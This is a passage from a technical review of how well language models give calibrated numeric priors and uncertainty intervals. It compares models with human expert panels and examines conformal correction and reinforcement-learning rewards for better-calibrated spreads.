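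The researchers tested this protection on a dataset whose true coefficients they had drawn at random, so Claude's guesses were bound to be wrong. With 20 observations, Claude's own prior raised the log-loss by 0.095 compared with the weak prior. Estimating the spread from the data reduced the increase to 0.023. The comparison somewhat favours the weak prior, because its spread happened to suit the random coefficients. Compared with a wider zero-centred prior, the adjusted version did no measurable harm.

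On the 18 external problems, the adjustment removed much of the harm and most of the benefit. These are the ten on which Flash-Lite's own prior had made a clear difference, with the change in error compared with the best classical method:

| Problem | Model's own spread | Spread set by the data |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency | −7.4% | −1.5% |
| Concrete strength | −4.7% | −8.5% |
| BNG-pharynx | −2.9% | +4.4% |
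| Bike sharing | −2.8% | −1.6% |
| Auction verification | −2.0% | +0.7% |
| Istanbul stock exchange | −1.7% | −0.7% |
| space_ga | +8.8% | +4.7% |
| BNG-echoMonths | +14.1% | +8.5% |
| Air quality | +17.5% | +4.3% |
| Pollen | +57.4% | +1.9% |

Across the 18 problems, the adjusted prior was clearly better than the best classical method on two and clearly worse on eight. It is more useful for limiting the harm when the model's means are wrong than for improving estimates. An analyst with good reason to trust those means would do slightly better to keep the model's standard deviations as well.

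The method can also understate uncertainty. When the gap between the data and the model is no larger than noise would produce, step 4 sets the variance to zero. The posterior then equals the model's means with no uncertainty, which 20 observations can't justify. This is probably one reason 90% intervals for the coefficients contained only 33% to 71% of the true values after the adjustment, compared with 60% to 81% under the model's own spread and 90% or more under the weak prior. Empirical Bayes centred on zero has a milder version of the same problem. The spread set from the data is therefore suitable for making predictions but not for reporting how certain a coefficient is.

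Zou and Liu prefer another variant, which mixes the adjusted prior with the weak one and weights each by how well it predicts the data. It halved the remaining harm on the random coefficients. On the external problems, they report that it was never more than 7.5% worse than the best of four policies: the weak prior, the elicited prior, the trust rule and the mixture itself. That comparison leaves out empirical Bayes. On BNG-echoMonths the mixture was the best of the four, but the published figures imply that its error was about 9% higher than that of the best classical prior. An analyst who can run empirical Bayes should therefore run it alongside any elicited prior and compare the two on data that neither has used.

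## Comparisons with human experts

The usual alternative to asking a model is asking people, whose intervals also tend to be too narrow. A model whose 90% intervals contain the true value 70% of the time is overconfident, but it may be less overconfident than the experts it would replace.

### How often people's intervals contain the truth

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews experiments in which people's 90% intervals typically contained the true value only 30% to 60% of the time. Most of these experiments asked students about things they knew little about, such as how long an Asian elephant is pregnant. The table below gives results for professionals in their own fields. The last row comes from studies described in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010), and the others come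 from the review.

| Experts | Stated level | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals in advertising, oil, money management and other fields | 90% and 95% | 40–60% |
| Exchange-rate forecasters, one day and one week ahead | 90% | 40–56% |
| Auditors estimating account balances | 98% | 93% |
| Epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists | 80% | 68% |

The auditors did much better than the others, but they had received detailed training in probability and could revise their answers. Their 50% and 80% intervals were too wide, so even they widened their intervals too little as the stated confidence level rose.

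McKenzie and colleagues asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals to answer 40 questions with interval estimates. Half of the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was the expert on one half. Experts' intervals were closer to the truth than novices' but also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. In a second experiment, both groups wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices.

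Expertise was still useful. For example, an expert who is typically off by 10 and gives intervals of plus or minus 7.5 has the same coverage as a novice who is typically off by 20 and gives plus or minus 15, but the expert's intervals are half as wide. Likewise, a model can be worth consulting for its estimates even if its coverage is no better than a weaker model's.

The largest body of evidence on working experts comes from Cooke's classical model, which tests experts with seed questions from their own field. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) analysed 33 studies that used the model, with 322 experts in total. Only 87 of the experts scored above 0.05 for calibration, the rough pass mark. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

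Colson and Cooke report scores rather than coverage, but the scoring formula allows a rough estimate of coverage. With ten seed questions, the most common number in these studies, an expert whose 90% intervals miss four answers can score at most 0.10. The maximum falls to 0.014 with five misses and 0.002 with six. The typical expert in the collection therefore probably missed about half of the answers, close to the results of the psychology experiments. The estimate is rough because an expert can also score badly by putting nearly every median on the same side of the truth.

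Some models do fairly well by this standard. In the forecasting test by Qin and Andriushchenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90% intervals missed only about two answers in ten. The 95% intervals that Hobor and colleagues collected from models missed more than half, which would be at best typical of an expert. The experts and the models answered different questions, so these figures show that the human standard is low but don't establish who would do better on the same questions.

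### What structured protocols improve

Protocols for combining experts' judgments can produce better estimates than a typical panel member. In one of the 33 studies, nine experts estimated what invasive species had cost the Great Lakes, and seven of them had calibration scores below 0.001. Weighting all nine equally gave a score of 0.044. Weighting them by performance gave a score of 0.93 and used only two of the experts. The equally weighted intervals were also 34% wider on average than the performance-weighted ones.

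That comparison favours performance weights because it scores them on the same questions used to set them. Colson and Cooke also describe a fairer test, which calculates the weights from some of the seed questions and scores the combination on the rest. On that test, performance weights outperformed equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

Weighting experts by past scores makes sense only if good performance persists. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) tested the opposite assumption, that differences between experts are just luck, by randomly scrambling the panels in 49 studies. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) concludes that expert performance persists.

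The method of combining the answers also matters. Suppose one expert gives a 90% interval of 10 to 20 and another gives 30 to 40. Averaging the bounds gives 20 to 30, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging the two probability distributions gives an interval from about 11 to 39. In the 33 studies, averaging the experts' percentiles scored below 0.05 in 18 cases, whereas averaging their distributions with equal weights never scored below 0.04. An analyst who collects intervals from several models can easily make the same mistake of averaging the bounds.

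Changing how the question is asked can also improve experts' intervals. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues used a four-step format that asks for a lower bound, an upper bound, a best guess and then the expert's confidence that the interval contains the truth. The 68% coverage in the table was substantially better than in earlier studies, and they found some evidence that the fourth step contributed to the improvement. Most of the earlier-described interval tests on models fixed the probability in advance, so they can't show whether models would also benefit from choosing their own.

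### Priors from models and from six psychologists

In *Had enough of experts?*, Selby and colleagues made one of the first direct comparisons between priors elicited from models and from people. They started from a published study in which six psychology researchers had placed chips in bins to show what effect sizes and correlations they considered typical in their specialisms. They then put similarly worded questions to GPT-4 and several open models of the same period, such as Llama 70B and Mistral 7B.

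For effect sizes, which measure the difference between two groups in standard deviations, most models centred their priors on small effects, but GPT-4 centred its prior on 0.5, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. For correlations, the models' priors had little in common with the experts'. GPT-4 gave a symmetric distribution with a single peak, while the other models gave "bathtub" shapes, with most of the probability at the two ends. A bathtub prior implies that a typical correlation is either negligible or nearly perfect, which few researchers in any field would believe.

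The models also differed in how much probability they put in the tails. For effect sizes, Mistral always used a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, and Llama used one with 5. The 99% interval extends 2.75 times the scale either side of the centre with 30 degrees of freedom, and 4.03 times with 5. A model that always gives the same figure is probably repeating a textbook default rather than reflecting how much psychologists know.

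Telling a model to play an expert in a particular subfield had no noticeable effect on its priors. Asking some models to play an expert, simulate a conference of experts or follow the SHELF protocol made their priors more cautious, with heavier tails. Nobody knows the true distribution of effect sizes in these subfields, so this experiment can show only whether the models' priors resembled those of six particular psychologists.

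Selby and colleagues also measured confidence on 25 invented questions about proportions, using the sum of a beta prior's two parameters, which is roughly the number of observations the prior is equivalent to. The beta prior for hypertension in the first section would count as 83 observations. GPT-4 was consistently more confident than the Llama models, and Mistral was occasionally extremely confident. Confidence did not clearly vary with the subject of the question, although a careful expert would presumably know more about some subjects than others.

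In their third experiment, which had checkable answers, the researchers asked models for the typical daily temperature and rainfall in December in 25 cities. They then calculated how many days of weather records a simple statistical model would need to predict as well as the language model's prior. In many cases it needed none, because the prior placed high confidence in wrong values. The priors did better for some larger cities, perhaps because more has been written about those cities. In a summary for general readers, the researchers conclude that language models "are not yet a substitute for human expertise" on numbers. The models they tested are now very old, so this conclusion may not hold for current ones.

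### Ten models answer SHELF questions

In the summer of 2025, an elicitation specialist gave ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the questions that human experts would answer in a SHELF exercise. One was about the length of the largest living giant squid, and the other was about how much UK mortality would fall if fine-particle air pollution dropped to the World Health Organization's guideline level. Each model received a dossier of evidence, was told to use nothing else, and answered each question five times.

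All ten models gave coherent first answers with reasons. But when the protocol required them to check and revise their numbers, about half sometimes made changes that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. A SHELF facilitator relies on this checking step to catch mistakes.

The models' final medians for the squid ranged from about 12 to 18 metres. The specialist thought that human experts might also differ this much, but no human panel answered the same questions. Nobody has measured the largest living squid, so nobody knows which model came closest. Even with known answers, two questions are too few to show whether a model's intervals contain the truth 90% of the time or 50%. The exercise shows that models could follow the protocol in 2025 with some supervision.

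It is also unclear how much the models relied on the dossier. The squid dossier is SHELF's own example, so it may have been in the training text, and an instruction can't remove what a model learned in training.

### A Delphi panel made of one model

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced a whole Delphi panel with language models. One model plays five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and each persona is given the same evidence. A model also acts as the mediator, summarising the estimates and arguments between rounds.

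A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. One GPT-5.1 reproduction of a human study took five minutes and cost $1.69.

Lorenz and Fritz mainly study the risk that AI poses to cybersecurity, where many of the quantities are impossible to observe, so they first tested their method on quantities they could check. They used three benchmarks that report how often AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one agent's success rate, showed the LLM personas the rest, and averaged the five estimates of the missing rate from a single round. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, these averages had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. They were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the average of the other rates.

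One of these correlations, for the benchmark BountyBench, is inflated by differences between types of task. BountyBench has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching software flaws. Agents rarely detect flaws but often patch them, so anyone who knows this gets a high correlation across all the tasks. Within each type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

The estimates improved greatly when the personas knew the agents' names. Without names, the correlations on the other two benchmarks were −0.22 and −0.40. Negative correlations don't necessarily mean that the personas did worse than chance, because they result partly from showing the personas the other agents' scores. If three agents score 10%, 20% and 60%, the averages of the other two agents' scores are 40%, 35% and 15%. Guessing this average always gives a correlation of −1, and a persona with no better information will tend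 towards that guess.

The personas also gave a "plausibility range" with each estimate. These ranges contained the true rate 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against interpreting them as calibrated intervals. The ranges also had no stated probability, so they would give an analyst little help in judging how uncertain an estimate is.

### How close the panel came to human panels

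Lorenz and Fritz then reproduced three studies of human experts. In the first, Murray and colleagues had asked two panels how likely an attacker would be to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of increasing ability. The two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by only 5.0 points, and therefore from the second by at least 11.6. Nobody knows which human panel was right. Claude Opus 4.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 12.8 points. Its estimates were generally higher than the first panel's, while the second panel's were lower, so it was even further from the second.

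The second study, by Barrett and colleagues, covered ten quantities in a model of ransomware attacks. The model panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. These are the final medians for criminals with access to the most capable AI:

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

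A risk model multiplies such estimates together, so disagreements between forecasters can compound. The human medians imply 12,000 attempts, GPT-5.1's imply about 8,400, and Opus 4.1's imply 157,500, about 13 times the human figure.

The third study covered sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. For 2050 under strong warming, both models estimated about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the model panels match human experts near known baselines but diverge when they extrapolate further.

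### Can passing such tests show that an estimate is reliable?

Because the true values can't be observed, Lorenz and Fritz test their method against conditions that any reliable estimator must meet. Its estimates must be accurate and calibrated on similar quantities with known answers, and must change sensibly in response to relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human experts as supporting evidence rather than a requirement, because experts can be wrong.

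Testing estimators on questions with checkable answers is a sound way to reject bad ones, but a much weaker way to accept good ones. A person who follows AI leaderboards closely could fill in missing success rates very well and still overestimate the number of ransomware gangs tenfold. The strength of the evidence depends on how similar the two tasks are. Colson and Cooke report that experts' performance on general knowledge questions doesn't predict their performance on questions in their field, which is why seed questions (the ones with known answers) have to resemble the real ones. Ranking AI agents with the other agents' scores in view seems rather different from estimating criminal behaviour.

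The calibration condition also needs to cover the stated uncertainty. The panels' average estimates mostly met the condition, but on one benchmark the stated ranges contained the truth 39% of the time, which would be too low for any confidence level a risk analyst is likely to want.

The evidence test is better at detecting a model that ignores evidence than one that overreacts to it. Lorenz and Fritz added recent ice-sheet measurements to the sea-level questions. These covered two to five years and differed from the earlier trend by 0.1 to 0.2 mm, less than their margins of error. GPT-5.1's median for the year 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 mm. A downward revision is defensible, since the ice sheets had not clearly accelerated, but it is hard to see why so few years of data should change a forecast for 2300 by a fifth. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the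 change is right.

Cooke examined 40 panels with 698 experts and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts whose intervals hit and missed on the same questions as their colleagues' tended to be more accurate when the panel as a whole was accurate, and less accurate when it was not. Agreement between a model and a human panel is even harder to interpret, because the model has learned from text that the experts and their colleagues wrote. The model and the panel may agree because they rely on the same literature, including its mistakes.

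### Do personas count as separate experts?

The results of Lorenz and Fritz suggest that personas affect estimates less than the choice of model does. On the ransomware questions, two personas of the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. Replacing all five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the malware estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

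Human experts are not fully independent either. In Cooke's 40 panels, the average correlation between experts was 0.39, calculated from where the true values fell in each expert's distribution. By the earlier formula for averaging correlated answers, the average of five such experts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. If model replies have errors as strongly correlated as Zou and Liu found for regression coefficients, averaging five of them is barely more accurate than using one.

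One question about the average ransom in ransomware attacks shows how a panel of personas can go wrong. The background sheet gave a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that the victim pays. The human experts estimated the payment when a victim pays, but with each model, four of the five personas started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The fifth Opus persona understood the question as the humans did and answered $575,000. After seeing the mediator's summary, it noted that its answer was an outlier and lowered it to $275,000, so the discussion made the panel more unanimous but less accurate. In GPT-5.1's panel, the persona in the minority kept its answer and correctly explained the disagreement.

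When the researchers reworded the question, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. The rewording was useful, but the researchers could see that something was wrong because they had human answers for comparison. On a new question without a human panel, they might have taken the close agreement between Opus's personas as a reason for confidence. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between different models, not by the final spread.

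*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes another Delphi procedure with simulated experts, which gives more weight to those whose answers vary less between rounds. A model that repeats a mistake would therefore get a high weight. The paper reports better calibration than the forecasting platform Metaculus, but only on a selected set of questions.

According to *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), giving models a persona by adding a person's gender, race or age to the prompt lowered their stated confidence even when their accuracy stayed the same.

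A panel of different models is a better idea. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) weights each model in a panel by its answers to seed questions, as Cooke's method does with human experts. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though they were not best on every measure. They helped most when some models were unreliable only on certain subjects. However, weights can't correct an error that all the models share, and both companies' models misread the ransom question in the same way.

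### People and models on the same questions

Comparisons are more informative when people and models answer the same questions and the answers are known. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, generated thousands of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, so that models were unlikely to have seen them. Five models answered the questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. People recruited online each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000.

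The human participants were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the participants, and o1 was slightly more accurate, but all five models were much more overconfident than the participants. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 (o1) to 60 (GPT-3.5) percentage points.

When people were certain, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. As confidence fell, people's accuracy fell more slowly than that of GPT-4o and o1. People who gave a probability of 50% were right 54% of the time, a drop of 27 points in accuracy for a 50-point drop in confidence. For GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence. At that rate, a model that is right 82% of the time when its stated confidence is 100% would be right only about 57% of the time when its stated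 confidence is 90%.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong Dunning–Kruger effect, in which those who know least fail to recognise how little they know. But the steep slope means that the models' confidence was quite informative about which answers were right. The models may just have expressed different levels of doubt within a narrow range at the top of the scale, a pattern also found in earlier tests of stated confidence. An analyst would have done well to treat a stated 90% as little better than a 50% chance of being right.

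These results don't carry over directly to intervals. Participants were only 4 points overconfident on these yes-or-no questions, whereas people's 90% intervals typically miss the stated level by 30 to 60 points. The models' disadvantage could be much smaller, or absent, when both give ranges. The participants were members of the public, not experts.

*Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, a study by the psychologist Don Moore, has no published results yet. It is listed on the Social Science Prediction Platform, where outsiders could predict its results until 30 November 2026. People and models guess how others answered survey questions, as in the game show *Family Feud*, and then estimate their own and others' performance. Of the study's three measures, the closest to giving intervals that are too narrow is overprecision, which means being too sure that one's estimate is accurate.

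### Replacing an expert, joining a panel or assisting one

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists simulated experts as a possible replacement for, or supplement to, human experts. The participants were interested because few people understand both AI development and fields such as biology or cybersecurity. They considered calibration an unresolved problem.

The evidence that language models can replace experts is weak. None of these comparisons gave current models and working experts the same questions from the experts' field, with known answers, and compared how often their intervals contained the answer. Researchers could test this by giving language models the seed questions from upcoming expert-elicitation studies that use the classical model, before the answers are public. Past studies are easier to obtain, but their answers may be in the training data.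 Until someone runs this test, the best argument for using a language model alone is that no expert is available or that the estimate isn't worth months of work. The alternative may then be the analyst's own guess, which is a much lower standard than a panel's estimate.

Adding a model to a panel is easier to defend, especially if the panel uses Cooke's weights, which would give a badly calibrated model little or no influence. The model should count as one member, no matter how many personas it plays. Sun and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between people's average confidence on a question and the models', which suggests that a model may be sure where people are not. This is encouraging for a mixed panel, though the correlation is for confidence rather than errors.

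Experts should give their own answers before they see the model's, because seeing a model's interval too early could improve a panel's estimates but make its intervals worse. In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues showed people a model's answer and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose by about 6 to 7 percentage points. Overconfidence, which started at about 4 points, rose by 4.2 points when people saw only the answer and by 7.6 when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. When the model was relatively unsure, its answers made people more confident but not more accurate.

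A model can also help without giving an estimate, by testing the questions, assembling evidence or challenging the panel's reasoning. Running the ransom question through a model for a few dollars, for example, would have revealed an ambiguity before nine experts spent time on it. Nello's *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* studies a related task, rewriting statements for a medical panel between rounds. These uses depend least on a model's calibration, since people still make the estimates and can discard a bad suggestion. But none of the experiments here measured whether using a model to find badly worded questions makes the panel's final intervals contain the truth more often.

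## Correcting the intervals with known answers

An analyst can't tell from one interval whether it is too narrow, but can measure how far a model's intervals usually miss on similar questions with known answers and widen new ones to match. Split conformal prediction does this with a rule that guarantees a chosen average coverage for similar questions. It uses one set of questions to set the correction and applies it to others.

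### Learning a margin from twenty questions

Suppose a model gives 90% intervals, in powers of ten, for 20 questions with known answers. The version that Epstein and colleagues used on FermiEval works like this:

1. Score each question by how far the truth lies outside the interval. For an interval from 10^3 to 10^5, a truth of 10^7 scores 2. A truth on one of the bounds scores 0, and a truth of 10^4, one power of ten inside, scores −1.
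2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Multiply the desired coverage by the number of questions plus one, and round up. Here 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, so the analyst takes the 19th score.
4. Subtract that score from the lower exponent of each new interval and add it to the upper one.

These are the invented scores:

| Score | Questions | Places in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 1–5 |
| 0 | 7 | 6–12 |
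| 1 | 4 | 13–16 |
| 2 | 2 | 17–18 |
| 3 | 1 | 19 |
| 6 | 1 | 20 |

The original intervals contained 12 of the 20 answers, or 60%. The 19th score is 3, so the margin is three powers of ten at each end, and a new interval from 10^10 to 10^12 becomes 10^7 to 10^15. For an underconfident model the margin can be negative, which narrows the intervals.

The rule works because the score of a new question of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. The widened interval misses only if that score lands in one of the top two places, which happens with probability at most 2/21, or about 9.5%. This bound holds for any model and any pattern of errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the one condition, that the old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference.

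### Widening by a multiple

A fixed margin would not have worked for Hobor and colleagues, whose questions mix percentages with salaries. They divided each error by the width of the stated interval:

score = |truth − estimate| / (upper − lower)

They then took the required score q in the same way and replaced each new interval with the estimate plus or minus q times the stated width.

For example, an estimate of 30% might have an interval from 27% to 33%, which is 6 points wide. If q is 2, the new interval extends twice that width, or 12 points, on each side of the estimate, from 18% to 42%. This makes it four times as wide as the original. A q of 0.5 would leave the interval unchanged, because the original extends half its width on each side.

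Hobor and colleagues report that q was typically between 2 and 5 and conclude that the intervals had to become 2 to 5 times as wide. But their formula makes the intervals 4 to 10 times as wide, and their coverage figures fit these larger factors better. If errors follow a bell curve, intervals that need to be 4 to 10 times as wide to cover 95% of the answers would originally have covered 16% to 38%, close to the 9% to 44% they observed. Factors of 2 to 5 would imply original coverage of 30% to 67%.

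Multiplying preserves the model's ranking of its answers by certainty, which helps if wider intervals go with larger errors. It can't widen an interval of zero width, which FermiEval's prompt explicitly allowed, whereas adding a margin can. Multiplying can also produce impossible values. With a q of 3, an interval from 2% to 8% around an estimate of 4% becomes −14% to 22%. The analyst can cut the interval off at zero without losing coverage.

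### What the corrections achieved

With the margins that Epstein and colleagues added, coverage on FermiEval's test questions came close to the requested level for all three models, including at 99%, where it had been about 65%. The interval scores also improved (lower is better):

| Level | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.0 → 21.6 | 27.9 → 20.8 | 28.9 → 23.3 |
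| 95% | 63.7 → 43.6 | 55.6 → 42.7 | 59.3 → 42.6 |
| 99% | 321.9 → 122.2 | 237.6 → 109.0 | 318.6 → 125.3 |

The correction lowered the average score by 59% at the 99% confidence level. The paper's abstract gives 54%, which matches the result for GPT-4o-mini alone. For that model, the corrected intervals also did better than those built from token probabilities at every confidence level.

Hobor and colleagues report that coverage approached 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset. They take this to confirm that the overconfidence is systematic and correctable. But conformal prediction would bring the coverage of almost any estimator close to the target, even one that answered at random, so the restored coverage is weak evidence about the model. Qin and Andriushchenko left the method out of their benchmark for a similar reason. They write that it is applied on top of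 a predictor and doesn't test whether a model can produce calibrated intervals itself.

Neither paper gives the average width of the corrected intervals, but the FermiEval scores put some limits on the widths and the size of the misses. When 99% of the intervals contain the true answer, the score equals the average width plus twice the average distance by which the other intervals miss. If GPT-4o-mini's score of 109 is in powers of ten, either its corrected intervals spanned at least 36 powers of ten on average, or those that missed did so by at least that much on average.

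That is hardly better than knowing nothing about the question. According to the paper, the vast majority of the benchmark's answers lie between 10^−20 and 10^40, so someone could give that range for every question. If 1% of the answers lay outside it, by 30 powers of ten on average, the score would be 60 + 200 × 0.3 = 120, about the same as the corrected models'. The 90% intervals are probably much more useful, because they don't have to allow for the most extreme errors.

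### How many known answers it takes

In the worked example, a 95% interval would need the 20th score (0.95 × 21 = 19.95), which is the highest one, so the margin doubles from 3 to 6. A 99% interval would need the 21st score, which doesn't exist. The rule then gives an interval of infinite width. These are the smallest numbers of questions that give a finite interval with the guarantee:

| Level | Questions needed |
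|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.8% | 499 |

Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions for each combination of model and subject. Fifteen is too few for their 95% intervals, but the practical harm is small because using the highest of 15 scores still gives an average coverage of at least 15/16, or 93.75%.

A larger problem is that their corrections depend on single questions. They set each group's correction using 30% of its answers, which is at most 30 because no group had more than 100. With 19 to 38 answers, the rule for 95% intervals always picks the highest score, so one badly misread question or one answer in the wrong unit could determine the width of every corrected interval in the group.

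The guarantee is also an average over the sets of questions an analyst might collect, so intervals corrected with one particular set may cover less than promised. With 30 questions, there is about a 4% chance that the corrected 95% intervals will cover less than 90% of new answers in the long run. With 19 questions, the chance is about 14%. FermiEval set its margins with 500 questions, so its corrected 90% intervals should cover between about 87% and 93% of new answers.

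### What the guarantee leaves out

The promised coverage is an average over all questions, so it can be much lower on some types of question than on others. If 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard, coverage of 98% on the easy ones and 58% on the hard ones still averages 90%. An analyst who asks mainly hard questions would then get coverage well below 90%. Correcting each type of question separately helps, which is why Hobor and colleagues treated each dataset separately. However, each type then needs its own set of known answers.

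The guarantee no longer holds when the new questions differ from the old ones or when the model changes. Hobor and colleagues warn that their corrections may not carry over to other subpopulations. *Range-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training with reward intervals, notes that further training can shift a model's responses away from those used to set the correction. An analyst should therefore ask the questions with known answers again when the provider updates the model.

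When only the mix of questions has changed, the analyst can reweight the scores. Suppose hospital questions make up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of the new questions. Each hospital score then counts three times as much, and the others count less. This method, weighted conformal inference, requires a good estimate of how the mix has changed. It can't help with a type of question that is missing from the calibration set.

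Correction also cannot supply information that the model lacks. Claude Opus 4.5 has a median error of 23% on population statistics. If errors follow a bell curve, its 95% interval around an estimate of 30% needs to extend about 20 points on each side, which may still be useful. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a median error of 91%, so its interval around the same estimate needs to extend 79 points on each side and would cover everything from 0% to 100%.

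### Finding comparable questions

Cooke's classical model also depends on comparable questions with known answers, called seed questions. The eight to ten he originally advised are just about enough to correct 90% intervals, but too few for 95% intervals. A human panel would tire answering hundreds of seed questions, whereas a language model can answer them for a few dollars. The main difficulty is finding that many suitable questions.

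A survey can supply known answers for population statistics. An analyst who wants the hypertension rate in a subgroup that the survey missed can ask the model about dozens of subgroups that it covered, using the same wording and format. OPENESTIMATE's program for drawing random subgroups would be a good starting point. For forecasts, the analyst can use earlier values of the same kind of quantity, as long as they became known after the model's training data ended. Where figures exist for some members of a group, such as the success rates of AI agents, the analyst can hide each figure in turn and ask the model to estimate it, as Lorenz and Fritz did.

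Calibration questions that the model can answer from memory make the correction too small. Suppose the model has memorised half of the answers and its intervals always contain them. A correction that gives 90% coverage overall would then give only 80% coverage for the answers the model has to estimate, and it presumably has to estimate the unknown quantity too.

A harder problem is that unmeasured quantities may differ from measured ones. People measure what is common, cheap to observe or important to a government, and they write more about it, so a model's errors may be larger on everything else. Calibration questions can't reveal this because they cover only measured quantities. Researchers could estimate the size of the problem by fitting the correction on one subject, such as health surveys, and testing it on another, such as job postings. For regression coefficients, an analyst can set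 a prior's spread from the data at hand instead of from calibration questions, as Zou and Liu did.

### Rewarding a model for the right spread

Developers can also train a model to give better intervals instead of correcting them afterwards. Much of the research on this kind of training concerns confidence in an answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for correct answers and penalizes misplaced confidence with a term based on the Brier score. According to a footnote in the paper, scoring a complete distribution over many possible answers is generally impractical for models that reason before answering.

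Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* by treating repeated answers as the distribution. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and those with higher rewards become more likely. Their main model, the small open Qwen3-4B, gave 12 answers to each training question.

A reward based on each answer's squared error teaches the model to give the same answer every time, because any variation around the best guess costs points. Park and colleagues instead score the whole set with the CRPS (lower is better), which for a set of answers is

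CRPS = (average distance to the truth) − ½ × (average distance between answers)

The second average covers all ordered pairs, including each answer paired with itself. Each answer's reward is how much it improves the set's score.

In their example, the truth is 5 and the answers are 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS is the average distance to the truth, 2, minus half the average distance between answers, 1.11, which gives 0.89. Without the 8, the score would rise to 1.25, so the reward for the 8 is 0.36. The reward for the 4 is the same, but the reward for the 3 is only 0.11 because it largely repeats the 4. Under squared error, the 8 would have been the worst answer.

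The researchers tested the new reward on five datasets about the running time and memory use of programs and the properties of molecules. The coverage of its 90% intervals was off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers and 42 for the squared-error reward. It also gave the best CRPS on four of the five datasets, and the estimates became more accurate.

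However, those coverage figures were measured after a further correction, which used known results to rescale the spread of each method's answers. Judging by other figures in the paper, the trained model still seems to have been very overconfident before this correction. On the three molecular datasets, its typical error was about three to eight times the standard deviation of its answers. If the errors followed a bell curve and the spread were the same for every molecule, uncorrected 90% intervals would have covered only about 17% to 37% of the true values.

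Another measurement supports this. On the running-time dataset, training with the new reward raised the share of questions with answers on both sides of the truth from 37.7% to 53.6%. With 12 independent answers from a calibrated distribution, the share would be about 85%, because the truth would be equally likely to take any of 13 places in the ranking, and 11 of those have answers on both sides.

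### Why a good reward can still fail

Even when the reward is a proper score, the training algorithm can undo the incentive to give accurate probabilities. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) rewarded yes-or-no forecasts with a logarithmic score, which is proper. On artificial data, training with a common algorithm called GRPO produced probabilities that were off by 24 percentage points on average. When the researchers removed the step that divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation, the error fell to 0.2 points and accuracy stayed the same.

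The division can cause overconfidence. Suppose an event happens 75% of the time and the model forecasts 75%. Raising the forecast slightly brings a small gain in three cases out of four and a loss three times as large in the fourth, so the gains and the loss cancel out. The division makes each gain and loss the same size. Raising the forecast then brings a net gain, and the forecast drifts towards 100%.

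Park and colleagues kept this division, which may be one reason their answers still varied too little. Its effect could be different for their reward, so the experiment would be worth repeating without the division.

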